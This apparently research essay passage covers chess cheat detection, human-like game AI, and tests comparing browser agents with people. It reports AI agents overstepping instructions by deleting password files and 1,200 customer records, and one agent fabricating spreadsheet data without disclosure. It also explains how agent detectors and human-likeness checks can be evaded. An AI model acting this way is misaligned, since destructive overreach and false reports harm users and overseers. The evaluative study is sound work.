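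The reward model and a larger one preferred the same answer in 76% of pairs when the answers were supported and in 58% when they contained unsupported tokens. Length may explain some of this gap, since longer answers have more chances to include an unsupported token, and training without the constraint pushed answers toward the maximum length. In a separate test with GPT-4o as the judge, the constrained model beat the original in 62% of comparisons, while a model trained without the constraint beat it in 47%.

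These results suggest that support constraints can make a flawed reward model safer to optimize. They are less informative about people, because the reference set consists of answers to prompts, and language models wrote most of those answers. The rule is also a next-word cutoff, so it has the same weaknesses under search.

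## Chess moves and the detection of engine help

A support constraint checks actions one at a time, while chess officials have to judge a whole series of actions by players, some of whom are trying to deceive them. A chess engine is a program that evaluates positions and chooses moves. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A top expert on chess cheating explains how AI has transformed human* (2022), code running on an ordinary phone can beat any human player. Players who secretly use an engine want their games to look like their own work, so officials ask whether a person of the player's strength could have played those games unaided.

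Chess is an easier case than text or office work because the rules limit the possible moves, an engine can grade each one, and Elo ratings measure each player's skill. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 75% of the points in games between them.

### Counting matches with the engine

FIDE, the international chess federation, has approved only one statistical method for judging cheating, which comes from Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and international chess master. It builds on skill parameters that Regan and Haworth introduced in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*. As Regan (2024) explains in *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess*, the model knows almost nothing about chess except the engine's value for each legal move. Let δ be the amount by which a move is worse than the best one. If the best move has probability p₁, any other move has probability

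p = p₁^E, where E = exp((δ/s)^c)

and p₁ takes the value that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. The parameter s measures sensitivity to small differences in value (lower is better), and c measures consistency in avoiding large mistakes. Suppose a position has three legal moves, with exponents E of 1, 2 and 3. Their probabilities are then 54%, 30% and 16%. A stronger player has a lower s, which raises the exponents of the inferior moves and shifts probability to the best one. The reference set consists of in-person games from 2010 to 2019, which link the parameters to ratings.

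To test a player, let r be the predicted probability of choosing the engine's first choice in a position, and let m be 1 if the player chose it and 0 otherwise. Summing over all positions gives

z = (Σm − Σr) / √Σr(1 − r)

With 200 positions and r = 0.5 in each, the expected number of matches is 100 and the standard deviation is √50, or 7.07. A z-score of 4 therefore requires at least 129 matches. According to Regan's *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* (2022), an honest player would reach that z-score about once in 31,574 tries.

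*Prof. Regan's statistical system explained* (2025) gives average match rates of 39% for players rated 1400, about 50% for those near 2100 and 61% for those at 2800. The 129 matches would therefore be almost impossible for a typical player rated 2100, but for a player rated 2800 their z-score is only 1.0.

The formula treats moves as independent, although a player's successive moves often belong to one plan. Regan corrects for this by lowering z-scores by 10% to 15%, which raises the requirement in the example to between 132 and 134 matches. He then checks that scores from honest play follow the bell curve, using millions of random resamples of the training games. FIDE uses a version that combines three such scores. One counts first-choice matches, one also counts moves of equal value, and one measures how much value the player's moves lost.

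The test flags play that is too good. A program choosing random legal moves would match the engine far less often than a human player, get a very low z-score and pass. A low score is therefore evidence against extensive engine help, but it does not show that a human chose the moves.

### Forced moves and false accusations

A raw match rate can mislead because some positions have only one sensible move. During the 2006 world championship, Veselin Topalov's team pointed out that Vladimir Kramnik's moves in one game matched an engine's more than 80% of the time. ChessBase's *Is Hans Niemann cheating?* recounts that Regan confirmed the figure but found that many of the matching moves were forced. Regan told The Spectrum that Niemann, a grandmaster at the center of a 2022 cheating controversy, matched the engine 71% of the time in one game, but that the model had projected 69% because the good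 moves were easy to find.

Regan's system therefore has two stages. A quick screening compares a player with broad averages, and a full test, which takes hours per game, examines the particular positions. The full test most commonly shows that the positions were more clear-cut than usual, which lowers the score.

Choosing which moves to test after seeing them can also make honest play look suspicious. Regan analyzed the two 2024 Candidates tournaments, where the players' average rating was 2627. They played at well above 3000, higher than any human's rating, on moves they made within five seconds, and at about 2200 on moves that took at least ten minutes. Quick moves are probably easier on average, so a complaint based only on quick moves could make an honest grandmaster look superhuman.

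How strongly a high z-score suggests cheating also depends on how common cheating is. Regan estimates that one in 5,000 to 10,000 players cheats in person, compared with one in 50 to 200 online. Among 30,000 online players with a 2% cheating rate, 600 cheat, and about one honest player has a z-score of 4 or more. Among 30,000 in-person players, only three to six cheat, and about one honest player still scores that high, so the same score is much weaker evidence of cheating.

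FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) set the threshold at 4.25 online and 5.00 in person. A player who scores above it has to rebut a presumption of cheating. A score of 2.50 can support other evidence. These thresholds make false rejections rare, but a careful cheat can get a lot of engine help and still score below them.

### Models that predict human moves

Regan's model predicts a player's choices from an engine's evaluations. Other models learn directly from human games, much as a language model learns from text. Maia is a set of networks, each trained on about ten million online games between players of similar rating. *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, which treats a game as a sequence of tokens and predicts how long people think and when they resign, as well as their moves. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues,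 2026) introduced Maia-3 and compared these models on 884,049 positions from fast online games, excluding opening moves and moves made with little time left.

| Model | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|
| Maia, using the closest rating | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 53.7% |
| Allie | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

A membership test that accepted only Maia-3's top prediction would reject 43% of human moves. Better models may reduce this share, but *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) argues that the maximum accuracy for predicting amateurs' moves is far below 100%, because a player does not always choose the same move in the same position.

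Setting a low probability threshold instead would still reject many games. If one human move in 50 has a probability below 1%, about 55% of players would make at least one such move in a 40-move game. About 100 of every 10,000 players would choose a move with a probability of 1%, so its rarity is weak evidence about whether a human played it.

A test could instead compare a player's moves with their own past games. *Matilda* (2026) notes that tuning Maia to an individual improves its accuracy by four to five percentage points but requires at least 5,000 games, while a newer method works with about 20.

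Chess models also give some probability to moves that should have none. Allie gives illegal moves a combined probability of about 0.2%, so sampling 40 moves without checking the rules would produce an illegal one in about 8% of games. A short program can remove these moves, but no comparable rule identifies the legal moves that no human would play.

A series of moves, like a passage of text, can be beyond human reach even if every move in it is ordinary. A player who finds the engine's first choice half the time has about one chance in a trillion of finding it in 40 positions in a row. Regan's formula gives such a series a z-score of 6.3.

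### Where the good moves fall

A total count of engine matches doesn't show which positions they came from. *Chess Signatures of Play* (Turk and Polson, 2026) proves that Regan's z-score stays the same when good and bad moves are reassigned among the same positions, because the predicted terms depend only on the positions and the observed term depends only on the total number of matches. A player's average loss of value per move also stays the same under this reassignment.

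Suppose a player has a 90% chance of finding the engine's move in each of two easy positions and a 30% chance in each of two hard ones. Matching the engine only in the easy positions and matching it only in the hard ones both give a z-score of −0.5. But the first pattern has a probability of 0.9² × 0.7², or about 40%, and the second has a probability of 0.1² × 0.3², or 0.09%. Regan's per-move probabilities are therefore enough to distinguish the two patterns, but summing the matches discards that information.

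Turk and Polson's alternative measures whether good moves tend to follow hard positions:

A = ½ Σ q_t (c_(t−1) − c_(t+1))

Here q_t is the quality of move t and c_t is the difficulty of the position. They compute this and five similar measures for each game, then take the Mahalanobis distance from a set of honest games. The evidence accumulates in three steps:

1. Convert the distance into a p-value by comparing it with the honest games.
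2. Convert the p-value into a factor that averages at most 1 for honest play. For example, a p-value of 0.5 gives a factor of 0.64, and 0.01 gives 4.45.
3. Multiply the factors from successive games, and flag the player if the product reaches 100.

Ville's inequality guarantees that an honest player's product has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however many games officials monitor. Repeating an ordinary z-test after every round would give an honest player more and more chances to fail it. The guarantee assumes that the games are independent and that the reference games represent the player's honest play. In one simulated match, two very unusual games each multiplied the product by almost 18, and it passed 100 in the tenth game.

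Turk and Polson simulated 400 matches at each level of help, with 40 moves per game.

| Level of help | AUROC for one game | Matches flagged within 60 games |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 0.53 | 0.8% |
| Mild | 0.56 | 2.5% |
| Moderate | 0.62 | 46% |
| Blatant | 0.71 | 98% |

The test flagged none of the 400 honest matches. When it flagged blatant help, the median time to detection was 14 games.

All of these players are synthetic. A formula generated the difficulty of the positions and the quality of the moves, without any chess games. An honest player's moves get worse as the current position gets harder, while an assisted player's moves get better just after a hard position. The measure A is designed to detect this same delay.

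A real cheat who consults an engine in a hard position would normally play the good move in that same position. If move quality rises in proportion to the current difficulty, the terms of A cancel almost completely, and the measure stays near zero, as it does for an honest player. The other five measures might still respond, but they added almost nothing in the main simulation. The 98% is therefore evidence that the test detects the pattern it was built to detect, but it doesn't measure how often the test would catch real cheats. Turk and Polson propose testing the method next on real games with labeled engine moves added.

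Another simulation gave players the average accuracy of Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, but shifted their good moves toward the hard positions. Regan's z-score could not distinguish the altered games from the originals, while the new test flagged 61% of these players within 40 games. When the engine instead helped a little on every move, a detector based on averages had an AUROC of 1.000, compared with 0.592 for the new measures. Combining the two detectors gave an AUROC of 0.987 on this kind of help and 0.938 on selective help, so it makes sense to use both.

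### How much a few engine moves help

A cheat may need very little help from an engine. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) had the engine Stockfish play itself at a rating of 1500, while a version rated 3190 could replace a limited number of White's moves. A win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5, and each average score covered a million games.

Without help, White's average score was 0.515. Replacing five moves at random raised this only to 0.585, but replacing one well-chosen move raised it to 0.705, and replacing two raised it to 0.822. By the Elo formula, the gains from one and two well-chosen replacements are about 140 and 255 rating points. The strong engine replaced a move when the estimated gain from helping immediately exceeded the expected gain from waiting for a better opportunity by a margin that Keren tuned.

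People would probably benefit less than engines, because they are more likely to waste an advantage. Keren compared the engine games with online games between people of similar rating and estimated that one engine move would raise a human's score to about 0.63. The Los Angeles Times reports that a move or two at a critical moment can be enough for some top players to win. An experiment with engines rated 1500 does not test this.

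Such a cheat would be hard to detect by counting how often the player's moves match the engine's. Suppose a player takes two engine moves in each of nine games, with 200 relevant positions in total. Even if the player would have missed all 18 moves without help, the expected number of matches rises only from 100 to 118, a z-score of 2.5. If the player would have found half of them anyway, the expected z-score is 1.3. Turk and Polson's test would do little better, since it had almost no power over 40 games when the engine supplied five or fewer of a player's 40 moves per game. With eight engine moves per game it flagged 15% of the simulated players, and with twelve it flagged 79%.

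Each of these games may be well within human support. If the player would find each of the two moves 20% of the time without help, they would find both in 4% of games. The probability of doing so in nine games in a row is about one in four trillion. An official who knew which 18 moves mattered would have overwhelming evidence, but a count over all 200 positions dilutes it. The official would also need a rule for identifying critical positions before seeing the moves, to avoid picking the ones that look most suspicious.

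FIDE does not rely on moves alone. Its rules also penalize players who bring a phone into the playing hall or refuse a search.

### Stronger play that stays close to human moves

Human move models can also help a program play better while staying close to how people play. A program that only imitates people often plays worse than they do. For example, the Maia model for players rated 1900 to 1999 appears to be weaker than those players except in very fast games, probably in part because people look ahead while the model chooses a move without searching.

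Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, added a search that repeatedly examines the move with the highest value of

Q(a) + k × τ(a) × √N / (N(a) + 1)

Here Q(a) is the estimated value of move a, τ(a) is its probability under the human model, N is the number of examinations so far and N(a) is the number of examinations of a. The program then chooses each move with a probability equal to that move's share of the examinations. A large k keeps the search close to the human model, and a small k lets it follow the estimated values. The table shows the percentage of human moves predicted with 50 examinations per position.

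| Players | No search | Best k | k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1 | 51.3 | 47.4 |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4 | 52.9 | 50.1 |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2 | 54.3 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.5 | 57.1 |

In both games, the program with search won more than 85% of its games against the same model without search. In chess, the gain in accuracy was larger for stronger players, which fits the idea that they plan further ahead.

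Jacob and colleagues did not test the chess and Go programs against people, but Zhang and colleagues tested Allie against them. Against opponents rated 2500, search raised Allie's performance rating from 2136 to 2528, while its prediction accuracy went from 55.7% to 55.9%. Allie searched longer where it predicted that a person would think longer. When the same total search was spread evenly over all positions, the rating reached only 2318. These results show that search can close the gap between a program that imitates humans and strong human players, but not that it can produce play beyond human ability.

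Diplomacy gives better evidence of improvement over people. In this board game, seven players choose their moves simultaneously, and they cannot talk in the version that Jacob and colleagues used. The researchers penalized their program for KL divergence from a human model. With one penalty weight, the program predicted human moves as accurately as the model did and scored 1.4 times as much. With a much lighter penalty, it scored about 5% higher than search without a penalty and predicted human moves about 6% better.

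All of these searches considered at most 30 actions per player, sampled from those to which the human model gave the highest probabilities. Even the search without a penalty was therefore limited to a rough estimate of human support, but it predicted people's actions less accurately than the searches with one. Restricting the options excluded most unlikely actions, but the penalty was still needed to make the program choose each action about as often as people do.

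Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, then trained a program called Diplodocus with a similar penalty. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, each game had one program and six humans. Two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores among participants who played more than two games. Diplodocus predicted that the other players would stay close to the human model but penalized its own moves less for departing from it, so its strength may come partly from playing less like a human.

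A program that predicts human moves accurately may still play moves outside human support. If it predicts 54.3% of human moves, it prefers a different move in the other 45.7% of positions, and nobody might ever play that move. Jacob and colleagues found that, after an adjustment, search in chess and Go better matched the whole distribution of human moves. This is stronger evidence, but an average over human moves is a poor way to detect rare inhuman ones. The chess and Go search approximates a penalty on the divergence from the human model to the program, which does little to discourage inhuman moves. The Diplomacy penalty uses the divergence from the program to the human model, but it still has the general weakness of a KL penalty toward an imperfect imitation.

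A program could also exceed human ability while playing only moves that humans play. If it played the engine's first choice in 65% of positions, compared with 61% for players rated 2800, its expected z-score relative to those players would be 1.2 after 200 positions. Reaching FIDE's threshold of 5 for in-person games would take about 3,700 positions, or roughly 170 games.

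## Browser and computer agents compared with human users

A recording of an agent using a web browser raises two separate questions: whether the agent typed, scrolled, moved the pointer and timed its actions as a person would, and whether a person in the same position would have taken those actions at all. In chess, officials can judge the choice of move by itself, because the move is the same whether the player makes it quickly or slowly.

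Suppose a company asks an agent to clean up a customer database by removing test entries. The agent also deletes the only copies of 1,200 inactive customers' records to make the list look tidier. It types at the pace of an office worker and moves the pointer smoothly, so a test of execution would accept the session, although perhaps no employee would have deleted those records. A second agent removes only the test entries, as any employee might, but the same test would reject its session because it pastes its text and jumps from button to button.

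The first case is plausible, since *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 incident in which an agent from the company Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records.

### How agents type, scroll and point

In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) studied how seven browsing agents execute tasks. These agents use a language model to operate a web browser for a user. Five were commercial products, including ChatGPT Agent and Claude for Chrome, and two were open-source. The researchers built a website that recorded keystrokes, scrolling and mouse events. They gave the agents and 56 students the same three tasks: booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. They collected 1,000 sessions per agent and 546 from the students.

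The students moved the pointer continuously, while every agent's pointer jumped straight to the place it clicked. Several agents pasted text or filled in fields without keystrokes. The three that normally typed left average gaps of 1 to 10 milliseconds between keys, far shorter and more regular than the students'. All the agents scrolled in discrete jumps, and most scrolled for less time than the students did.

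The researchers trained a classifier, also called FP-Agent, on 50 measures of this behavior and 418 features of the browser, such as screen size and fonts. The table shows its F1 score for each of the eight classes (the seven agents and humans). F1 is high only if the classifier finds most members of a class and rarely puts anything else in it. For the last column, the researchers trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third.

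| Features | F1, all tasks in training | F1, new task |
|---|---|---|
| Browser only | 0.82 | – |
| Behavior only | 0.9994 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

Browser features probably help on a new task because the same machines appear in training and testing. The locally run agents used a few test computers, and the students' browsers had 57 different fingerprints, so the classifier may partly be recognizing laptops. The behavioral scores better show how well it recognizes human execution on a new task, though in some of its errors it may only be mistaking one agent for another.

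Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria also tested the free bot-management tools of Cloudflare, a website security company. With its AI-blocking options turned on, Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, and the other six agents completed the tasks. Manus is on Cloudflare's list of verified bots, so it had probably identified itself. FP-Agent detected all seven agents, but it had been trained on sessions from all of them, so the comparison is weak evidence of how either system would handle a new agent.

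Other studies also find that agents and people are easy to tell apart, with some reservations. The four classifiers in *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) correctly identified all 24 human visits in the test set as human, but 24 visits are too few to rule out an error rate of 10%. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) reports human-like mouse behavior in Skyvern, one of the agents whose pointer jumped in the FP-Agent tests, so the signs that reveal an agent may depend on its version or the website.

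A test built on these signs would reject some people, because password managers fill in fields without keystrokes and many blind users navigate by keyboard alone. The signs also come largely from the software that operates the browser, so different software could give the cleanup agent an office worker's typing rhythm without changing which records it deletes.

### Recognizing known sources and unfamiliar ones

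In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the language model behind an agent. They had 14 models attempt the same 1,050 tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon. All the models used the same harness, the software that shows a model each page and carries out the actions it chooses. A script on each page recorded the agents' actions, and the researchers computed 41 measures from them, such as the time between actions and the position of clicks.

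Classifiers identified the 14 models with an average F1 between 73% and 79% on the four sets of tasks, compared with about 7% for guessing. The easiest model to identify, Seed-2.0-Lite, had an F1 of 96% on one set of Wikipedia questions. In a separate experiment with six models, the patterns that identified a model also depended on its harness. Classifiers scored 0.80 to 0.83 when they were trained and tested on the same harness, but 0.10 to 0.21 when they were tested on a different one, close to the 0.17 expected from guessing. Training on both harnesses brought the scores back to between 0.74 and 0.81.

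In these closed-set results, every test session comes from a source in the training data. In open-set recognition, the classifier must also detect sessions from unknown sources. To test this, Lugoloobi and colleagues left one model at a time out of the training data and measured how well the classifier separated that model's sessions from those of the known models. The AUROC was above 0.6 for most models and reached 0.84 for GPT-5.4 on one set of tasks. But Seed-2.0-Lite scored 0.47, 0.46 and 0.38 on three of the four sets, which means the classifier rated its sessions as more familiar than those of the known models more often than not.

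A model that is easy to identify once a classifier has seen it can be hard to notice before then. Suppose that model A pauses for anywhere between 1 and 9 seconds before each action, while model S always pauses for 5 seconds. A classifier that has seen both learns that steady five-second pauses indicate S, but one that has never seen S confidently assigns the session to A because five seconds is in the middle of A's range.

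This matters for a membership test because "human" is one of the known classes, and sessions from an unfamiliar machine may end up in it. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, measured this error in detectors trained only on people and simulated bots. When Claude operated a browser in 1,025 sessions, three of the four detectors labeled 30% to 39% of the sessions as human. Adding a class for agents eliminated the error, but this required agent sessions to train on. (The people in this study were solving CAPTCHAs while the agents did other tasks, which may have made them easier to separate.)

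According to the FP-Agent paper, the classifier is not designed to identify agents it wasn't trained on. It would be useful to train it on the paper's data with one of the seven agents left out, then count how often it labels that agent's sessions as human.

Open-set recognition is even harder when applied to the actions an agent chooses, because a developer can collect sessions from most popular agents, but nobody can list everything an employee would never do to a customer database.

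### Whether a person would have deleted the records

Several studies measure how often agents do more than the user asked. Qu and colleagues tested four coding agents on 500 harmless requests, in about 7,500 runs. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to tidy a folder that contained two junk files, two project files and an old file with the only copy of some production passwords. Three of the four agents deleted the password file.

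Three of the agents exceeded their instructions in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model. The fourth, which stops to ask before continuing, exceeded them in 0.2% to 4.5%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% across agent products, so the product affects which actions the model chooses as well as how it carries them out.

The wording of a request also affects how agents behave. When Qu and colleagues removed a statement of what the user had authorized, one agent's rate rose from 0% to 17.1%. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) analyzed wording changes that led computer-use agents to cause damage. In 35.6% of cases, the new wording emphasized a clean or minimal final result, which agents achieved by deleting or overwriting the originals.

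None of this shows that a person would have acted differently. Qu and colleagues define a violation by what the user authorized, and employees also exceed their instructions and delete the wrong files. If 3 in 100 office workers would delete the password file, deleting it is within effective support at a floor of 1%, however bad the decision. An auditor could distinguish an agent that deleted it every time only by combining many runs, as chess officials combine games.

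Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, measure agents against what a reasonable user would expect, a standard closer to human behavior. They cut 100 real coding sessions partway through and had a language model play the user from there. It steered the sessions toward three situations, including one in which the agent's own login fails and a colleague's is available. They ran three recent models on all 300 combinations of session and situation, and a judge model gave them average overeagerness scores of 1.4 to 1.5 on a 10-point scale.

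Another judge found the continued sessions about as realistic as the originals, so researchers could also use the method to get the missing human comparison. They could give programmers the same cut sessions and record what the programmers do next.

### Agents and workers on the same tasks

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) compared the steps people and agents take. They hired three freelancers for each of 16 tasks, which ranged from data analysis to logo design, and gave the same tasks to four agents. The 48 human recordings averaged 981 actions and the 64 agent recordings averaged 34, partly because an agent can enter a whole file in one action. To make the recordings comparable, the researchers divided them into larger steps, such as cleaning the data or making slides. A language model then matched the steps in pairs of recordings, and the researchers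 corrected the matches by hand.

| Comparison | Steps matched |
|---|---|
| People and agents | 83.0% |
| People who used no AI tools, with one another | 84.0% |
| People who used AI for single steps, with people who used none | 76.8% |
| People who used AI for the whole task, with people who used none | 40.3% |
| Agents and people who wrote programs, in finer steps | 34.9% |
| Agents and people who used other tools, in finer steps | 7.1% |

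By the broad measure, agents resembled people about as much as people resembled one another, and 99.8% of the matched steps occurred in the same order. A 50% cutoff would accept the average agent but reject the average person who handed the whole task to AI. The finer steps matched much less often because the agents wrote programs for nearly everything, including visual design, while people mostly used ordinary applications.

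Broad steps can also hide the action that matters. An agent that could not read scanned bills invented plausible amounts and put them in a spreadsheet without disclosing that it had made them up. Wang, Shao and colleagues note that the automatic description of a step often repeats the user's instruction, such as extracting data from five receipts, even when the agent fabricated the data. A description of the database session might similarly read "clean up old entries" and match an employee's step exactly.

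Shahnovsky and Dror (2026), in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, recorded 794 human routes through tasks on WebArena, a benchmark of realistic websites. An agent that chose one step at a time stayed closer to the human routes than one that planned the whole task in advance. But if the score were the share of human steps matched, an agent could match every step and also delete customer records without lowering its score. A membership test would therefore also have to examine the agent's steps that have no human counterpart.

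A single reference route can also cause false rejections, because people complete the same task in different ways. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) lists the minimum steps for 369 desktop tasks, which makes it a good standard for efficiency but a poor record of what people usually do.

### Collecting comparable human records

Larger datasets record what people do when nobody assigns them a task. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 31,865 Amazon shopping sessions with 230,965 actions. The best model without extra training correctly predicted 11.86% of next actions, and a small model trained on the sessions correctly predicted 17.26%. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) labeled more than 360,000 actions from a month of phone use by 20 people. Its model predicted sequences of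 actions, and a language model judged how similar each sequence was to what the person did next. Of the predicted sequences, 17.1% scored at least 0.5 out of 1.

A model with low accuracy may still estimate support well, since a person often has many reasonable next actions. Coverage is a bigger problem because records of shopping and phone use are unlikely to show what employees do with inactive customers in a company database.

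To find out, researchers would have to give many people the same instructions, page and earlier actions as the agent. If none of 300 people deleted the customers, the human rate would be below 1% with 95% confidence. Workers in the study by Wang, Shao and colleagues charged an average of $24.79 per task. At that price, testing 300 people in one situation would cost about $7,400, and lowering the bound to one in 1,000 would cost ten times as much. Starting each person just before the decision would reduce the cost.

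The result would also depend on who takes part. A database administrator may look for a backup before deleting anything, while a temporary worker may not know that backups exist. People may delete more freely in an experiment because the records don't belong to real customers.

### From keystrokes to effects

Human records are useful only when the level of description captures the relevant part of an action. The cleanup session, for example, looks different at each level.

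| Level | What the agent does | What a matching human record would show |
|---|---|---|
| Keystroke | Types "inactive" into the search box at an office worker's pace | People operate the page this way |
| Tool call | Selects every result and clicks "Delete" | People use this function |
| Plan | Removes old entries to shorten the list | People clean up databases this way |
| Effect | Destroys the only copy of 1,200 customer records | People cause this kind of loss during a cleanup |

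Almost every session is unique at the keystroke level, so a test has to use summary measures like those in FP-Agent. At the next two levels, the harmful session may match thousands of harmless ones. The effect distinguishes deleting customer entries from deleting test entries, but recording the effect requires information that may not be on the screen, such as whether a backup exists.

Comparing effects alone is not enough either. An employee who loses the records because a backup turns out to be faulty has behaved differently from one who deletes them to shorten a list. A test could require human examples that match both the plan and the effect. Optimizing against that test would then favor harm that the description leaves out. For example, if the test counted only deleted records, the agent could overwrite them with blanks instead.

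How an action is carried out can also change its effect. An employee who deletes 1,200 records one at a time has many chances to notice the mistake, and so does a colleague, whereas nobody can catch it partway through if an agent deletes them all with one command.

### Situations no person has faced

Some situations have no human record at any level of description. Suppose the company runs a thousand copies of the agent, each on a different customer database. If 1% of employees would misread the instructions and delete the inactive customers, each copy's deletion is within effective support at a floor of 1%. A thousand employees working independently would damage about ten databases, and the probability that all of them would make the mistake is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰. But copies of one model with the same instructions may all make it, and a test that examined each trajectory separately would accept all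 thousand deletions.

One solution is to treat the thousand runs as a single action by whoever started them. The closest human case is then an administrator who runs a script on a thousand databases, and researchers could record how administrators do this. Many would probably try the script on one database first and check the result, so the test could check for a similar trial run.

This does not help with a copy that takes the other copies into account. No person has ever had to choose an action while 999 duplicates of that person faced the same choice, so there is no human frequency to estimate. Researchers could ask people what they would do, but answers to a hypothetical question are weak evidence of behavior. They could also record the instructions a person gives when put in charge of the thousand copies, but those would be a supervisor's choices rather than a copy's.

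A language model would still give every possible action a probability when there are no human records of the situation. An agent that is supposed to stay within human behavior would be safer treating the lack of records as a reason to stop and ask, as Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator does when its models disagree. An agent that stopped at every unfamiliar page would be useless, so developers would have to decide which differences matter, such as going from one database to a thousand, and which usually don't, such as a new button layout.
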